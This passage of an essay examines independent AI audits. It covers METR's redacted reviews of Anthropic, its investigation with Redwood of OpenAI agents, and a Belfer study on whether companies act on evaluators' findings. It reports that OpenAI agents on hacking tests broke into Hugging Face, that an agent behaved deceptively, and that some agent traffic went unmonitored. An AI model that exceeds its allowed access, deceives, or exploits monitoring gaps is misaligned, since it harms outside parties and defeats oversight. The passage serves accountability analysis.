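This silent exit makes it hard to draw conclusions from who took part. A company with an embarrassing private report would have the strongest reason to leave, and readers couldn't hold its silence against it because they would never learn that it had joined. METR may have been right to offer the exit in a first attempt, since companies might otherwise have refused to join for fear of being trapped. But the March review used a better compromise. Anthropic could veto publication, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so readers could at least have noticed a veto.

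METR acknowledges other compromises. It set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes the report much less useful to a bank choosing between Google's and OpenAI's models, even though METR had private information about both companies.

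### The investigations at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research looked into the attack and reported on it in August. METR describes this work on its home page as a "brief independent investigation".

The agreement with OpenAI let the investigators examine how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack, but not what caused the behaviour. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient. OpenAI paid for the computing they used, which cost about $400,000. That is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at the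 lowest level.

A review's narrow scope can keep more from the public than redaction does. If nobody investigates whether an attack was part of a wider pattern, there is no finding to redact, and the auditor can truthfully state that the company redacted nothing important. Because METR and Redwood published their scope, critics were at least able to identify the missing questions, which they did within days.

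The full report also disclosed a weakness in the investigators' method that a short summary would probably have left out. They had too little time to read all the agents' records, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 models to analyse them. A footnote described one case in which this analysis made an agent's behaviour sound much less deceptive than it was. Readers who know this can put less trust in the findings that depended on automated analysis.

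Much less is public about a second project, in which METR and Redwood spent three weeks at OpenAI testing how it monitors its own agents. According to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI removed large portions of the 61-page report, so the public can read only a summary. Le Fil IA also reports that up to 25 per cent of the traffic from agents built on OpenAI's more capable models was not monitored at all. Le Fil IA is an automated French news service and was summarising an article in The Decoder, so these details may be imprecise.

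That figure is useful to the public and gives an attacker very little information. But outsiders also need to know what the unmonitored agents were doing. The gap matters far less if they were mostly formatting documents than if they could change the code that trains the next model. An auditor could probably disclose which it was without describing any exploitable weakness.

### Two reviews of the same Anthropic report

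Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed two parts of it under very different conditions. For the first review, METR's staff read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards or training. They described the report as far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend.

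Anthropic made no redactions to this review, but it had withheld some examples from the public version of its own report. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even someone who had carefully read everything Anthropic published would have been too confident in it. METR corrected this without revealing the examples, by stating that they made the monitoring look weaker. Auditors should say how withheld evidence affected their conclusions whenever they can, because readers who are told only that examples were removed have to guess whether those examples were reassuring or alarming.

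The second project was much larger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two or three full-time staff, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

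METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a better reason than most appeals to trade secrets, because if very fast AI progress is dangerous, helping every developer go faster harms the public as well as Anthropic. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the loss more serious, because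 a second expert is most likely to disagree with the first when the evidence is ambiguous.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

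If the true figure was 1.97, Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but many readers would have imagined something like 1.5. "Roughly two" would have been shorter and more informative without helping competitors. An auditor who must confirm that a company's summary is fair should object to this kind of wording, which a check for false statements would miss.

### How to read a redaction statement

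In most of these reviews METR included a redaction statement, its public account of whether the company removed anything and whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions. The company's rights and the resulting changes varied a good deal:

| METR document | Company's rights over the text | Changes the company required |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic, October 2025 | Check before publication | None |
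| Review of Anthropic, March 2026 | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Review of Anthropic, May 2026 | Redaction and veto | None |
| Report on four companies, May 2026 | Redaction and silent exit | METR removed some supporting details |
| Review of Anthropic, 20 October 2026 | Redaction and veto | None |
| Assessment of Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Redaction | METR removed most of the evidence it found most informative |

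Anthropic required hardly any changes to the reviews it could have vetoed, and the most to the one for which METR had extensive access. A likely reason is that a reviewer who spends eleven weeks inside the company learns far more confidential information than one who reads a single report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness. The public may still have learned more from the heavily redacted November assessment than it could have from an unredacted review of a single document.

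If METR writes that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, an outside expert can examine the published argument and treat any weakness in it as real. If METR writes that important evidence is missing, the expert knows that the conclusion depends partly on trust in METR. Without a statement, a weak argument might be the result of poor work or heavy redaction.

But a clean statement covers only what mattered to the auditor's conclusions, and a reader may have a different question. Suppose the vendor with 40 controls redacted the row on its weak filter. Because the auditor judged all three exceptions immaterial, it could truthfully state that nothing removed was important to its conclusions. The bank that wanted to serve Spanish speakers would not know that the vendor had removed the row it needed.

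METR acknowledges that the companies in its report on four companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that these removals did not lead it to qualify its redaction statement. It describes deciding whether a redaction was important enough to mention as "a subjective judgment call".

An auditor could address this by adding a sentence for particular readers, such as "we removed details of one exception that may matter to customers using the agent in languages other than English." The vendor might resist because the sentence reveals the subject of the redaction. But it would reveal much less to an attacker than the original row, and the bank would know what to ask for under a confidentiality agreement.

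A redaction statement also can't cover what the auditor never saw, what the auditor chose to leave out, or reviews that a company blocked entirely. To learn about these gaps, readers need each review's scope and terms of access, and a public notice when the review starts.

### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two anonymous sources familiar with the talks.

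The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable because evaluators may learn how a company trains its best models and later join a competitor. But a ban on working at two companies at once could make it harder to produce reports like METR's on four companies, and an evaluator who works at only one company can't tell the public how it compares with the others.

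Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. In its reviews, for example, METR used the amount of computing power behind a model to judge how capable the model was likely to be, and that information is also valuable to competitors.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and that OpenAI said its redactions protect confidential information. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get nearly the same access as employees and would publish its risk assessments. It also said that Anthropic cannot make all its safety information public because some could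 help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). METR has therefore won better terms than newer evaluators. Anthropic has some reason to be more careful with evaluators that haven't yet shown they can keep secrets, but they also have the least power to object if the company removes something merely because it is embarrassing, and the least reputation to lose by giving in.

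### Are these reviews independent?

Some critics think that reviews on such terms don't deserve to be called independent. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", even though Amodei has promised not to redact findings for being unfavourable. Both also worry that evaluators who work beside a company's staff will become too friendly with them to criticise the company.

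Critics of the Hugging Face investigation argued that no other industry would call it independent, because OpenAI had set the questions, could redact the answers, paid for the computing and could decide whether to invite METR back.

METR concedes much of this. It wrote in May that its pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that its work depends on good relationships with companies. But it stands by its claims and conclusions. After the 2025 review, it reported that Anthropic's check had led to no changes in its conclusions or tone. In the spring of 2026, it said it wanted to end general vetoes and let companies make only redactions. The four-company report and the later arrangement with Anthropic were steps in that direction.

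METR's record partly supports its reply. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, reported that withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look worse, and suggested that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold that the company had not acknowledged. A captured reviewer would have been unlikely to publish all three. But METR admits that it also decided not to make some criticisms, and outsiders can't count those.

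The critics' objection about scope is stronger. A reviewer can answer questions honestly and still have no say in choosing them. A developer that dislikes a voluntary review can also decline the next one without explanation, which is even easier than replacing an auditor, as X did after a critical audit under the EU's Digital Services Act. Every public report should therefore state who chose the questions, who paid for what, and which requests for access the developer refused, none of which would reveal a trade secret.

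### Outside findings in system cards

Many evaluators publish no report of their own, or one that few people read, so the public depends on the developer's account. Developers usually give it in a system card, a document released with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. In Appendix F of their paper, Brundage and colleagues find that system cards report outside evaluations unevenly. If a card names an evaluator but leaves out its results, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing, had too little time, or found something the developer preferred not to include.

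Two documents from the same company can describe the same evidence differently. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reported a survey in which three employees initially thought it likely that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and two thought this was already possible. Anthropic's sabotage risk report gave the survey result as "0 of 16". METR noticed the difference because it had read both documents closely, which few customers would do.

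System cards could describe each outside evaluation in a fixed format that lists the evaluator's name, the dates, the access given, the main result in the evaluator's own words, and a link to any separate report. This would take half a page, and blank entries would be easy to spot.

### Do companies act on the findings?

The Belfer Center's November 2026 study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, looked for signs that outside evaluations had led to changes. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 as meeting their criteria for significant risk.

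The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

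The Belfer Center's researchers measured only what companies had documented, so the 86 per cent figure doesn't mean that companies ignored six findings in seven. A developer might fix a weakness quietly, or fix it for several reasons and not credit the evaluator. It may also have good reason not to announce a repair to a security flaw. Some of the reports came from academics, and the developer had no agreement to respond to them.

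The study is still a strong argument against assuming that publication alone will lead to repairs. It fits the accounting evidence that longer audit reports changed companies' wording more clearly than their conduct. Anthropic also responded to METR in 2025 and early 2026 largely by changing its risk reports. Those changes were worthwhile because more accurate reports help everyone who reads them, but they aren't the same as better safeguards.

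An undocumented repair is nearly as unhelpful to deployers as no repair. A bank that reads about a weak filter in March and hears nothing more won't know in September whether it still needs to pay for a second one. The EU already requires large platforms to respond publicly to their auditors' recommendations. AI developers could do the same in the table of controls, with one column for the company's response and another for the date the auditor retested the control.
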